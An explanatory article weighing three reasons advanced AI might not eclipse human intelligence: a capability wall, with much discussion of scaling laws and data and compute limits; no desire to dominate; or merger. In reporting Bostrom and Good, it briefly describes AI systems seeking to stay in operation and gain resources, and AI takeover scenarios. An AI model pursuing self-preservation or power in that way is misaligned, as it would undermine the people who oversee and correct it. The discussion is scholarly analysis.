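# Ways advanced AI might fail to overtake biological intelligence: a capability wall, no desire to dominate, or merger with living minds

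## Why many expect machines to overtake biological minds

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of engineering that builds computer systems to do what people do by thinking, such as translating, proving theorems or planning a project. Since the 1960s, some mathematicians, philosophers and astronomers have predicted that these systems will become far better at such work than any person and then replace humans as the main force shaping the future. Together, these two changes would be an eclipse of biological intelligence.

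Sceptics see three ways machines could fail to overtake biological minds. AI might stop improving, very capable machines might have no desire to dominate anyone, or humans and machines might join so closely that they aren't rivals. Each doubt concerns a different step of the argument that machines will overtake biological minds, and the doubts are hard to judge without seeing that argument in its strongest form.

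### Exceeding, displacing and harming

Writers often conflate the claims that machines will exceed humans in capability, that they will displace humans, and that they will harm humans. None of these claims implies another. The program AlphaGo, for example, plays the board game Go better than any person but has not displaced anyone from running human affairs.

Machines may not need superior minds to displace biological ones. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, the historian of astronomy Steven Dick (2003) quotes the novelist Samuel Butler, who complained in 1863 that machines were gaining ground and that more people every day became slaves to tending them. Butler was writing about steam-age machinery, which could not think. Machines need even less to harm biological minds than to displace them. Dick gives the example of Fred Saberhagen's science-fiction Berserkers, which fall short of true intelligence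 and exist only to find and destroy life.

Some of those who most confidently expect displacement do not regard it as harm. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that machines would usurp the human race, and that humans could take pride in them as descendants. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected willing people to have their brains scanned and live on as software. Whether either outcome would be a loss is a question about values, which the definition of eclipse leaves open.

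### The argument

In its standard form the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Machines can become far more capable than humans at nearly everything that shapes events.
2. Machines that capable will pursue goals.
3. Those machines will be separate from humans, a second party with aims of its own.
4. So machines, and not humans, will determine the future.

Two joints in this are looser than they look. Premise 1 says what machines *can* become, while the conclusion says what *will* happen, so the argument also needs somebody to go on building better machines. And the step to the conclusion assumes that greater capability brings power over events, which is a claim about the world as much as about minds. The premises also have to hold together. A reader who gives each of the three an 80 percent chance, and treats them as independent, ends up at about 51 percent for all three. (They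 are probably not independent: the same commercial pressure that makes systems more capable also pushes developers to make them act on their own.)

### Good and Bostrom

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the first premise its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could then do the same. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

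Much of this follows from the definition, since a machine that beats every human at every intellectual task also beats its own designers at design. The definition does not show that anyone can build the first such machine, or that each round of improvement will be as easy as the one before. Researchers have since tried to model the second question, but Good said little about the first. The scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that a machine with human intelligence would be pointless, since people already have a cheaper way to make human brains. Good agreed that a human-level machine would not be worth the money, but answered, without giving a calculation, that at double the cost it could probably exhibit ultraintelligence.

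Irving John Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, in a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. Nobody built one by then. The error counts against his timing more than his reasoning, but it shows how little that reasoning helps predict when such a machine might be built.

Good wrote only briefly and cautiously about goals and control. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. He valued it at a "megakeynes", a million times one estimate of the economist J. M. Keynes's value to the world, but was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative, because the human race might become redundant. He also expected that, until the machine arrived, people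 and computers working in very close partnership would do the best intellectual work.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence, much as Good had, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. He then turned to goals, arguing that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis), and that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources (instrumental convergence). If he is right, a machine could end up competing with people for the same things without hating anyone.

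In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers broke the capability premise into stages, which helps show where it could fail. First, AI has to match human intelligence. Chalmers thought it could, because the brain is a mechanical system that other materials should be able to reproduce, and because blind evolution has already produced intelligence. People then have to extend the method past the human level, as they have extended most technologies. Finally, the improved systems have to help build still better ones. AI could hit a capability wall, a point beyond which more effort yields little or no gain in what it can do, at any of these stages.

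### The astronomers' version

A separate group reached a similar conclusion while thinking about extraterrestrials. The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) has mostly involved listening for radio signals from Earth-like planets. Using three estimates, Dick argued that SETI researchers had left out what happens to a technological society over very long periods.

The first is the possible age of intelligence. The universe is 13.7 billion years old, and the oldest Sun-like stars formed about 12.5 billion years ago. If intelligence takes some five billion years to evolve, as on Earth, the earliest minds could be about seven and a half billion years old. The second is how long a technological civilization lasts. Humanity is the only known case and shows only that one can last at least 100 years, though Dick thought the lifetime was probably much longer. Third, he held that cultural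 evolution is faster than biological evolution. He relied here on what he called the Intelligence Principle, that a society will improve intelligence to the extent it can, because a society that chooses not to will fall behind those that do. This principle supplies the step from "can" to "will" that is missing from the standard argument.

Dick drew a timetable from these in which a civilization stays biological for less than about 100 years after it enters the computer age. Human-machine hybrids fill the period from 100 to 1,000 years. After 1,000 years the civilization is "postbiological", with artificial intelligence as its main form of mind. He divided a biological phase of about a thousand years by a billion years of available time and concluded that only about one civilization in a million is biological.

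That figure deserves little weight, because both numbers in the division are guesses and the ratio would be far smaller if machine civilizations were also short-lived. Dick conceded that there is no widely accepted theory of cultural evolution, and that without one he could only extrapolate current trends.

Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute in California, argued in *What ET Will Look Like and Why We Should Care* (Shostak, 2009) that a species that invents communication technology develops synthetic intelligence soon afterwards. He warned that searches aimed at habitable planets may therefore be chasing "a very short-lived prey". In *Introduction*, an editorial for a set of papers on the nature of aliens, Shostak (2017) put the gap at a century or two and wrote that "we are engineering our successors". In a conference talk reported by Wall (2016) in *Electronic E.T.*, he said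 this might take until 2100 or 2250, but that the difference does not matter on a cosmic scale.

In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, the astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio argue that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of organic brains. They say humans may already be close to those limits, which computers do not face. They think inorganic intelligence might overtake humans within another century or two and then persist for billions of years, which would make human-level organic intelligence "just a brief phase". They do not expect the machines to be warlike, because the machines would be designed rather than shaped by natural selection, and might lead "quiet, contemplative lives".

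The astronomers add less evidence than their number suggests. An essay in Nautilus lists Dick, Shostak, Rees and the physicist Paul Davies as sharing the postbiological view. But Dick took his expectations about machines largely from Moravec and Kurzweil, and everyone in the group extrapolates from the single case of Earth. SETI has detected no signals, which is as consistent with an empty galaxy as with one full of machines. Smithsonian Magazine reports that some scientists disagree with the postbiological view, arguing that machines can become only as smart as their designers. That cannot be right as a general rule, since AlphaGo played Go better than any of its designers, but success at one game does not show that machines can surpass their designers in general intelligence.

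The astronomers add a longer timescale to the argument. A sceptic who expects AI to stall for fifty years is predicting a delay, and by the astronomers' reckoning even a delay of a few centuries changes nothing. A capability wall would refute their version of the argument only if it were close to permanent.

### Brains and computers compared

The strongest support for the idea that machines can go well past humans comes from comparing the physical speeds of brains and computers. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, as Bostrom notes, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Nerve signals travel at no more than 120 metres a second, but signals between processors can travel as light, about two and a half million times faster.

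Enlarging a brain is also hard. A baby's head has to pass through the birth canal, and the human brain makes up 2 percent of body weight but already uses 20 percent of the body's energy at rest, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*. Even if evolution solved both problems, signals would take longer to cross a bigger brain because its cells lie further apart. They take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's. Thicker nerve fibres carry signals faster, but doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use and adds only about 40 percent to its speed.

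Making nerve fibres thinner makes their signals noisier. Nerve cells produce their pulses with protein valves called ion channels, which heat alone can open. A thick fibre has so many channels that one accidental opening has little effect. The Cambridge neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that in fibres below about 150 to 200 nanometres in diameter, a single accidental opening can set off a false signal. The thinnest fibres in the brain probably misfire about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would misfire more than 100 times a second. Laughlin expects diminishing returns from further investment in the brain rather than a hard ceiling on its function.

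Transistors face a similar trade-off between size, noise and energy. But engineers can start again with a different technology, while natural selection has to modify the parts that animals already have. The skull also limits the size of a brain, whereas data centre operators can add chips, buildings and power lines for as long as money and electricity last.

Parts of this comparison overstate the machine's advantage. The brain does an enormous number of things at once, so a clock that ticks ten million times faster does not make a mind ten million times faster. In 1965 Good expected computers to gain a million-fold advantage in pulse speed, but because the cortex has some five billion neurons with thousands of connections each, he concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" too. The brain also runs on only roughly 20 watts. Biological minds could improve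 as well. Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of 1,000 embryos by genetic screening might add up to 24 points of IQ, and that repeating this over generations could add much more. But each ordinary human generation takes decades, while chips improve within years.

Speed and size may matter less than what people can do with a mind stored as a file. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, lists six advantages of digital over biological intelligence.

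| Advantage | Digital system | Human being |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of input and output | Takes in several books within seconds | Needs hours for one book |
| Speed of internal processing | Rises with more computing power, through faster steps or more steps at once | Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second |
| Working memory and memorization | Already memorizes large parts of the internet | At most ten million statements learned in a lifetime, by Good's estimate |
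| Independence from hardware | Can move to a newer or more efficient computer, perhaps while running | Depends on one ageing brain |
| Exact copying | Operators can duplicate the program with all its memories, store it, halt it and restart it | A child inherits none of its parents' memories |
| Sharing of experience | Similar copies can pool even the raw signals from which they learn | People have to put what they learned into words |

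Because developers hold the complete program, they can also edit it, test the result, keep the version that does better, and run as many copies of it as their machines allow. Nobody can edit or copy a trained surgeon's mind this way. Genewein and colleagues stress that all six advantages grow as computers improve. Humans also gain from faster computers, but they gain less, so the gap widens.

Genewein and colleagues report one counterargument, from the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence. He holds that people think in deep abstractions because they can share information only slowly and so have to work out what matters. A machine without that limit might never develop the habit. Genewein and colleagues answer that training on human writing seems to pass on at least some human abstractions, but they leave open whether that is enough.

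### Why a halt at the human level looks unlikely

Most leading AI systems are large language models, programs with billions of adjustable numbers. In training, the program predicts the next piece of a text, drawn from a large part of everything people have written, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. Developers then train it further on scored tasks, which strengthens whatever led to success.

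*Scaling* means training bigger models on more data with more computing power, or "compute". Performance has tended to improve along an approximate power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error that training can still remove by roughly the same fraction. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. An *agent* is a model that software runs in a loop with tools. It receives a task, takes a step such as running a program, reads the result and chooses the next step.

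Genewein and colleagues use "AGI", artificial general intelligence, for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Their bar for artificial superintelligence is far higher than Good's or Bostrom's. It has to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They place both on a single scale, which the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. An agent π has the score

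Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all tasks μ that a computer could in principle pose, V is how well the agent does on a task, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so that simpler tasks count for more. Nobody can compute the score exactly. It matters here because the human level is just one point along it, with nothing in the mathematics to make progress stop there.

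Genewein and colleagues conclude that it is "unlikely" that AI would plateau at or near human intelligence. The argument draws on the table above. If developers reach a system as capable as an ordinary person, they can run it faster, give it more memory, copy it many times and let the copies share what they learn. The resulting organization would be more capable than any individual human even if nobody improved the underlying design. How much more capable it became would depend on when further compute stopped producing worthwhile gains, and on limits that apply to any intelligence, such as the speed of light and the time that physical experiments take.

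Genewein and colleagues write that a plateau is unlikely, at least if one counts collectives of AI systems as well as single ones. The qualification matters because they take seriously an "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that systems trained on human concepts cannot form new ones. They suggest that a model trained only on knowledge from before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. Such a barrier could hold each system near the human level, so that all further progress would have to come from using more systems together. Adding systems does not always help, since a thousand average chess players in committee would probably still lose to a grandmaster. Genewein and colleagues accept that returns may diminish quickly as groups grow and become harder to coordinate.

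The claim is also limited to what happens after machines match an ordinary person across the board. It gives good reason to doubt a wall exactly at the human level, but much less reason to doubt one below it. Genewein and colleagues make this point about the current method, whose limits they call "not fully understood".

### Where the sceptics part from the argument

Those who expect a capability wall think machines cannot become far more capable than humans, or at least not by any method within reach. A society could also impose a wall deliberately. Dick cites Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway, who wrote in 1966 that a society could avoid domination by intelligent automata only by keeping them distinctly below its own level and regularly destroying them or wiping their memories. Genewein and colleagues also list a deliberate slowdown among the possible bottlenecks, but note that economic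 and international competition pushes against it.

Others accept that machines could surpass people in capability but deny that capability brings goals. On this view, a machine could answer every question better than any person and still want nothing, or nothing that would lead it to take charge. Rees and Livio partly agree, since they see no reason for designed minds to be aggressive, but they still expect machines to take over. Anyone who argues that machines won't overtake biological minds because they lack desire therefore needs a stronger claim than that machines need not be aggressive.

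People who expect a merger deny that biological minds and machines will remain separate. The older writers disagree with them mainly about how long a merger would last. Good expected close partnership only until the ultraintelligent machine arrived, and Dick expected hybrids to last less than a thousand years. Shostak compared joining humans with machines to putting an engine in a horse, and thought somebody would soon drop the horse and build a Maserati. Anyone arguing for merger therefore has to show that the biological part would keep contributing something. Merger also makes eclipse harder to define, because Kurzweil's uploaded people would be machines descended from humans, and it is not obvious whether their construction or their descent should count.

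A false premise defeats the argument, but the conclusion could still come true in another way. Butler's factory hands served machines that had no goals. People might similarly hand over one decision after another to systems without goals, because the systems decide better or more cheaply, until humans are no longer in control.

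## The case that AI progress will hit a wall

A capability wall would undermine the first premise of the argument for eclipse, that machines can become far more capable than people. But AI would already have overtaken the best human experts if it stalled above their level, and a stall below that level would only be a delay if somebody later invented a better method.

### Kinds of ceiling

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord lists six ceilings that could stop AI systems from building ever better successors. These ceilings apply equally when people build the systems.

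| Ceiling | What would set it |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments and cannot see far ahead in chaotic systems |
| Intelligence per unit of resource | The best hardware and algorithms would still have only one star to draw on |
| Hardware paradigm | The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows |
| Algorithmic paradigm | The best possible neural network may make poor use of its computing power |
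| Training data | The data that developers can get hold little about many domains, especially what people do not put into words |
| Earlier limits | Limitations of the AI that starts the process stall it before any of the above |

Ord does not say how these ceilings compare with the human level. Two of them, the limit of intelligence itself and the limit of intelligence per unit of resource, lie well above any person, because people are not perfect reasoners and a brain runs on very little power. A sceptic therefore has to argue from the other four. Limits of hardware and algorithms would last only until someone replaced silicon chips or neural networks, which could take five years or a century.

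Progress so far is not enough to determine how high the ceiling is. Ord points out that growth which ends in a plateau often looks exponential at first, because the effect that eventually stops it starts out very small. Sceptics therefore need other reasons to expect a wall, and they point to the cost of progress and to the method itself.

### What scaling laws predict

Most of the dispute concerns pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Researchers measure the model's error as the *loss*, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

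At the AI company OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of many sizes for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that when developers divide compute sensibly between a bigger model and more text, the loss follows a simple formula:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is the compute and C₀ is a constant fitted to the results. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which lowers it by about 11 percent. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times. Each further cut of 11 percent takes ten times as much compute as the one before. These are diminishing returns in the strict sense, and the same law makes developers confident that bigger models will be better.

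Even the million-fold figure may be too hopeful. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula with a floor:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 stands for the unpredictability of the text, which no model can remove. The paper's model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion adjustable numbers and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. Only 0.25 of that could still be removed, so on this fit no amount of compute could halve the loss.

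Both formulas assume a fixed method, but methods improve. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the 2020 formula predicts that loss will fall 11 percent a year and halve in six years. By itself, then, the formula predicts steady progress rather than a wall for as long as the inputs keep multiplying.

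### Data, chips, electricity and money

The best-known forecast of a shortage in AI inputs concerns text. In *Will We Run Out of Data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), of the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public human text, though the total could be a third of that or three times as much. If the trends of the time continued, developers would be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. That would happen sooner if they "overtrained" small models, using more text than is efficient to make models that are cheap to run. In the first version of the paper, from 2022, the team had expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. They switched to a later date partly because filtered web pages proved better for training than they had assumed.

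Developers can stretch the stock of text a little by repeating it. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that up to four passes over the same text work almost as well as fresh text, after which the benefit fades. Synthetic data, which models write to train other models, could stretch the stock much further. But when Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained each generation of a model mainly on the output of the one before, in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, rare cases disappeared first and the later models produced nonsense. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that this collapse does not happen if developers keep the human data and add the synthetic data to it.

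Developers can also make synthetic data that is better than a model's ordinary output. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how a developer can improve a model's answers by letting it use far more compute than usual, then train on those answers. In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can first remove the wrong answers, but no such checker exists for a good business strategy or a tactful letter. The data ceiling is therefore more serious for skills that people rarely write down and that programs cannot grade.

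When chips are scarce, training a larger model competes with other uses for them. An article in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, examined why no company had trained a model with a hundred times the compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of the year in which the article appeared. A training run of 10^27 arithmetic operations would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for about three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments. These numbers date from when Nvidia's H100 was the standard chip, and they show a limit on what one company could do at the time more than on what anyone could build. A worse risk is that most advanced chips come from a single manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, as Mint's *The AI World Order, and India's place in it* notes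 in its summary of Stanford University's AI Index for 2026.

AI data centres have a capacity of 29.6 gigawatts, about the peak demand of New York, according to the same summary. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, written for Epoch AI, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) examined the limits set by power, chips, data and signal delays. They concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations, roughly ten thousand times the compute behind GPT-4, would be feasible by 2030, and that power and chips were the tightest constraints. On the 2020 formula, that increase in compute lowers the loss by 37 percent. An engineering estimate of this kind cannot fully account for local opposition. In November 2026, US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Constantin (2026) in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*.

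Developers may run out of money before they reach physical limits. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the cost of the largest training runs had been growing by a factor of 2.4 each year. At that rate, the cost of the largest run would rise from $1 billion to $80 billion in five years. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026), Ord argued more generally that the gains from compute are steady but require exponentially growing inputs, which cannot go on forever. He added that scaling could stop producing useful capabilities even if the official scaling laws continued to hold.

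Investors have doubts too. Newcomer reported that 80 percent of respondents to an informal poll at an AI industry summit thought the industry was in a bubble. A crash would slow spending, perhaps for years. But the data centres and published research would remain, so the risk of a crash is a better argument for a pause in progress than for a permanent wall.

### The Stanford panel

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), based at Stanford, asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. The 2026 panel of twelve, chaired by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, published *AI Goes Mainstream* in November. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists as the report's first takeaway that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but is now running into constraints on data and compute.

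According to Constantin, the panel's reasons are that new high-quality data are scarce and compute for the leading models costs too much. The panel also concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way", because its economic impact does not yet show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns.

The headline's claim that scaling is reaching its limit goes further than the panel did. According to Smith, the panel thinks the constraints are shifting the frontier towards reasoning and *inference-time compute*, the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer. Constantin reports that the panel also expects smarter algorithms and smaller models next. The panel called the pace of the past five years unprecedented and said that, if it is sustained, the next five should be as surprising. The panel is good authority that scaling has become an expensive way to make progress, but it did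 not predict that progress would stop.

### Loss and capability

Less than two weeks after the panel reported, OpenAI released figures that bear directly on whether pretraining has stopped improving models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the log-perplexity, or loss, of the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began to resolve open problems in mathematics.

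The loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76, or about 16 percent, which looks small next to the gains in ability that came with it. On the 2020 formula, a fall of that size corresponds to some 37 times the compute, though this is only a rough guide because OpenAI used different data and better methods. Pachocki stressed that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He was giving the standard reply to the argument from diminishing returns, which is that smaller improvements in loss need not mean smaller improvements in what a model can do. He also expects loss to fall more slowly as models near its unknown floor, while each small drop represents a larger leap in ability. If he is right, even a flat curve would be poor evidence of a wall. His claim is therefore hard to test, and it comes from a company that sells the models.

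The loss curve steepened in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fit two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The fit puts the change in February 2026, the same month in which Ord wrote that adding chips was becoming less effective for pretraining. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) took the data, which came from inside a closed laboratory, as confirmation that pretraining still works. Pachocki attributed the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation.

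One company's results on its own code are limited evidence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays Ord's worry that the curve's shape may be an artefact. Still, anyone who claimed in 2025 that pretraining had hit its ceiling now has to account for these figures.

Between 2022 and the end of 2025, the loss fell by only 0.022 a year, or less than 0.1 in total, yet models improved greatly. Mowshowitz concludes that most of the gains came from what developers did after pretraining. The main technique was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which means training on tasks that a program can score by checking the answers. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) described applying only this kind of training to a pretrained model. The model's score on the AIME, a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians,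 rose from 15.6 to 71 percent.

Models trained this way write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which lets them break a problem into steps and catch their own mistakes. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that on some benchmarks the gain matched what ten times the training compute would have produced. None of this improvement lowers the loss, as Pachocki acknowledges, so the scaling formula doesn't capture it.

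Researchers don't yet know whether these routes have their own ceiling. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than the plain pretrained models when each had one try, but fewer when each had hundreds. The extra training had apparently made good answers more likely without enabling the models to find new ones. Pachocki similarly describes reinforcement learning as a way to elicit abilities that pretraining has already created. If that is all it does, the gains will end once those abilities are fully elicited, and further progress will depend on pretraining again. But Yue and colleagues tested fairly small models after short training, and a longer run might teach a model methods it would never have found by chance.

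Ord adds that, even with unlimited compute, performance may plateau on tasks where no program can check the answer. He also expects the gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning to fade soon, but allows that researchers could always find a new way to use compute.

### Arguments from method

Some critics think more of every input would not be enough, because the systems learn the wrong thing or learn it in the wrong way. The most prominent is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. His argument against language models has three parts.

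One argument is that errors accumulate. A language model produces its answer one token at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, and nothing brings it back, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)^n. With e at 1 percent, that is 37 percent for 100 tokens and about 0.004 percent for 1,000. The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions are doubtful. Errors are not independent, many do no damage, and reasoning models do go back and correct themselves. Current systems can complete a page of working, and even a proof, which they could not do if the formula described them.

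LeCun's argument about data is harder to dismiss. He estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has received about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models had received from text. He thinks children learn common sense about objects and causes from this visual data, and that most of this knowledge never appears in writing. Critics answer that nearly all of the visual data is redundant, and that blind children also grow up to reason well. LeCun regards the redundancy as an advantage because it lets a learner discover regularities without a teacher.

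The last part of LeCun's argument is about planning. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argued that an intelligent system needs a world model, an internal simulator that predicts the results of its actions, so that it can compare plans before acting. He wants to train one on video and other sensory data to predict abstract descriptions of what comes next instead of every pixel. He does not expect machines to remain less intelligent than people. He thinks the wall applies to one algorithmic paradigm, and he is trying to build a system that gets past it.

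The psychologist Gary Marcus has made a different objection since the 1990s. He trained a simple neural network to repeat the number it received, using only even numbers in binary form. Because the last digit had always been 0 in training, the network could repeat new even numbers but failed on odd ones, even though a child would have seen the rule. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), Marcus argued that large networks still generalise well only near their training examples, that this makes them unreliable in unfamiliar cases, and that scaling them up will not fix the problem. He proposes combining networks with explicit symbols and rules.

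*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, seemed to support Marcus's view. The researchers gave reasoning models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs one at a time. Past a certain number of discs, the models failed completely, even when the researchers supplied the procedure. Critics pointed out that ten discs take 1,023 moves, so the longer answers strained the models' output limits, and that some of the other puzzles had no solution. A model that is allowed to write a short program solves the Tower of Hanoi easily, though Marcus can fairly reply that a program is the kind of symbolic machinery he recommended.

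GPT-4 appeared a year after he announced the wall, and OpenAI now claims its most striking results in mathematics, a field where he could have expected AI to struggle longest. His point about unevenness has held up better than his timing. Mint's summary of the AI Index reports that models with gold-medal performance in mathematics read an ordinary clock face correctly only about half the time, and that agents failed one task in three. Newer models may have improved on those figures. Unevenness also does less to prevent AI from overtaking people than it seems to, since a system can lack some human skills and still exceed people at most of what shapes events.

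Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who sat on the AI100 panel, disputes the belief that larger models are reliably better. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), she notes that small recent models regularly beat much larger old ones. Llama 3 with 8 billion weights (adjustable numbers) outperforms Falcon with 180 billion, which came out less than a year earlier. Much of a large network is redundant, so developers can remove many of its weights after training with little loss of performance. She argues that the network uses most of its capacity to memorize rare cases, which is a very inefficient way to learn them. She adds that scaling laws predict the loss during pretraining far better than they predict performance on real tasks.

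These are strong reasons to doubt that the biggest computer will always win, but weak reasons to expect a wall. If a model a twentieth of the size can do the same work a year later, better data and algorithms are producing progress that compute figures don't measure. Hooker herself expects the gains to move to such methods, including using more compute when the model answers. OpenAI's figures for 2026 suggest that its researchers have also found a good deal left to gain from pretraining.

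### Minds as complex systems

LeCun, Marcus and Hooker all allow that some other kind of machine might overtake people. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue instead that no computer will ever match human intelligence, whatever the method.

1. Human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and nervous system in their surroundings.
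2. To engineer the same capacity in a computer, people would need a mathematical model that predicts how such a system behaves.
3. Nobody can build an adequate model of that kind for a complex system.
4. So nobody can engineer human-level intelligence in a computer.

Most of their argument defends the third step. A complex system, in their sense, keeps changing its elements and how they interact, takes in energy from outside, and behaves differently in each new context. It has no fixed set of possible states to write equations for. They say machine learning does not avoid this problem, because a trained model captures the statistical pattern in a sample, and a complex system does not keep producing the same pattern. Their main example is conversation. Each remark changes what the next one can mean, so past conversations are not a representative sample of future ones.

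The second step is the weak one, because a machine does not have to predict what a particular mathematician will think next to prove a theorem. It may use quite different means, as AlphaGo did when it beat players whose brains nobody could model. Brains themselves evolved without anyone having a theory of how they work. Training is similar in that engineers often cannot explain the mechanisms it produces.

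Evidence from conversation also counts against the argument. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time and then say which was which. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a particular character, people took it for the human 73 percent of the time. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that five minutes with a stranger is an easy test, and that the real test is years of dealings in which people's aims and circumstances change. Systems that learn mostly from past data may well do worse on that test, and experiments can check whether they do. But a weakness in one kind of machine would not prove that no machine could ever cope with such change.

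## The case that machines will have no desire to dominate

If AI progress meets no wall and machines become far more capable than people, the argument for eclipse still depends on its second premise, that such machines will pursue goals, and on the expectation that those goals will set them against people. Many psychologists, biologists and computer scientists think the argument fails here. They think people expect clever machines to want power because the clever beings people know best are other people.

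### Drives that natural selection built

Animals feel hunger and fear because animals without them starved or were eaten, and left fewer descendants. Where animals live in groups and food or mates are scarce, the same process favours those that fight for rank, since the winners eat and breed first. None of this requires reasoning. Even a bacterium, which has no brain, changes direction when the food around it thins out. Engineers do not breed machines for survival, so a machine could reason without hunger, fear or ambition.

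LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this case in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* in 2019. They described intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and argued that intelligence, like horns, does not itself create a drive to dominate. They pointed out that female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans do not seek dominance either. LeCun and Zador concluded that dominance-seeking is more closely linked to testosterone than to intelligence.

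In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that human reasoning comes with rivalry because a competitive process produced human brains, and that an engineer has no need to copy both. Elephants are good evidence for the narrow point that intelligence alone does not produce an appetite for rank, since males and females presumably differ little in intelligence but differ greatly in that appetite.

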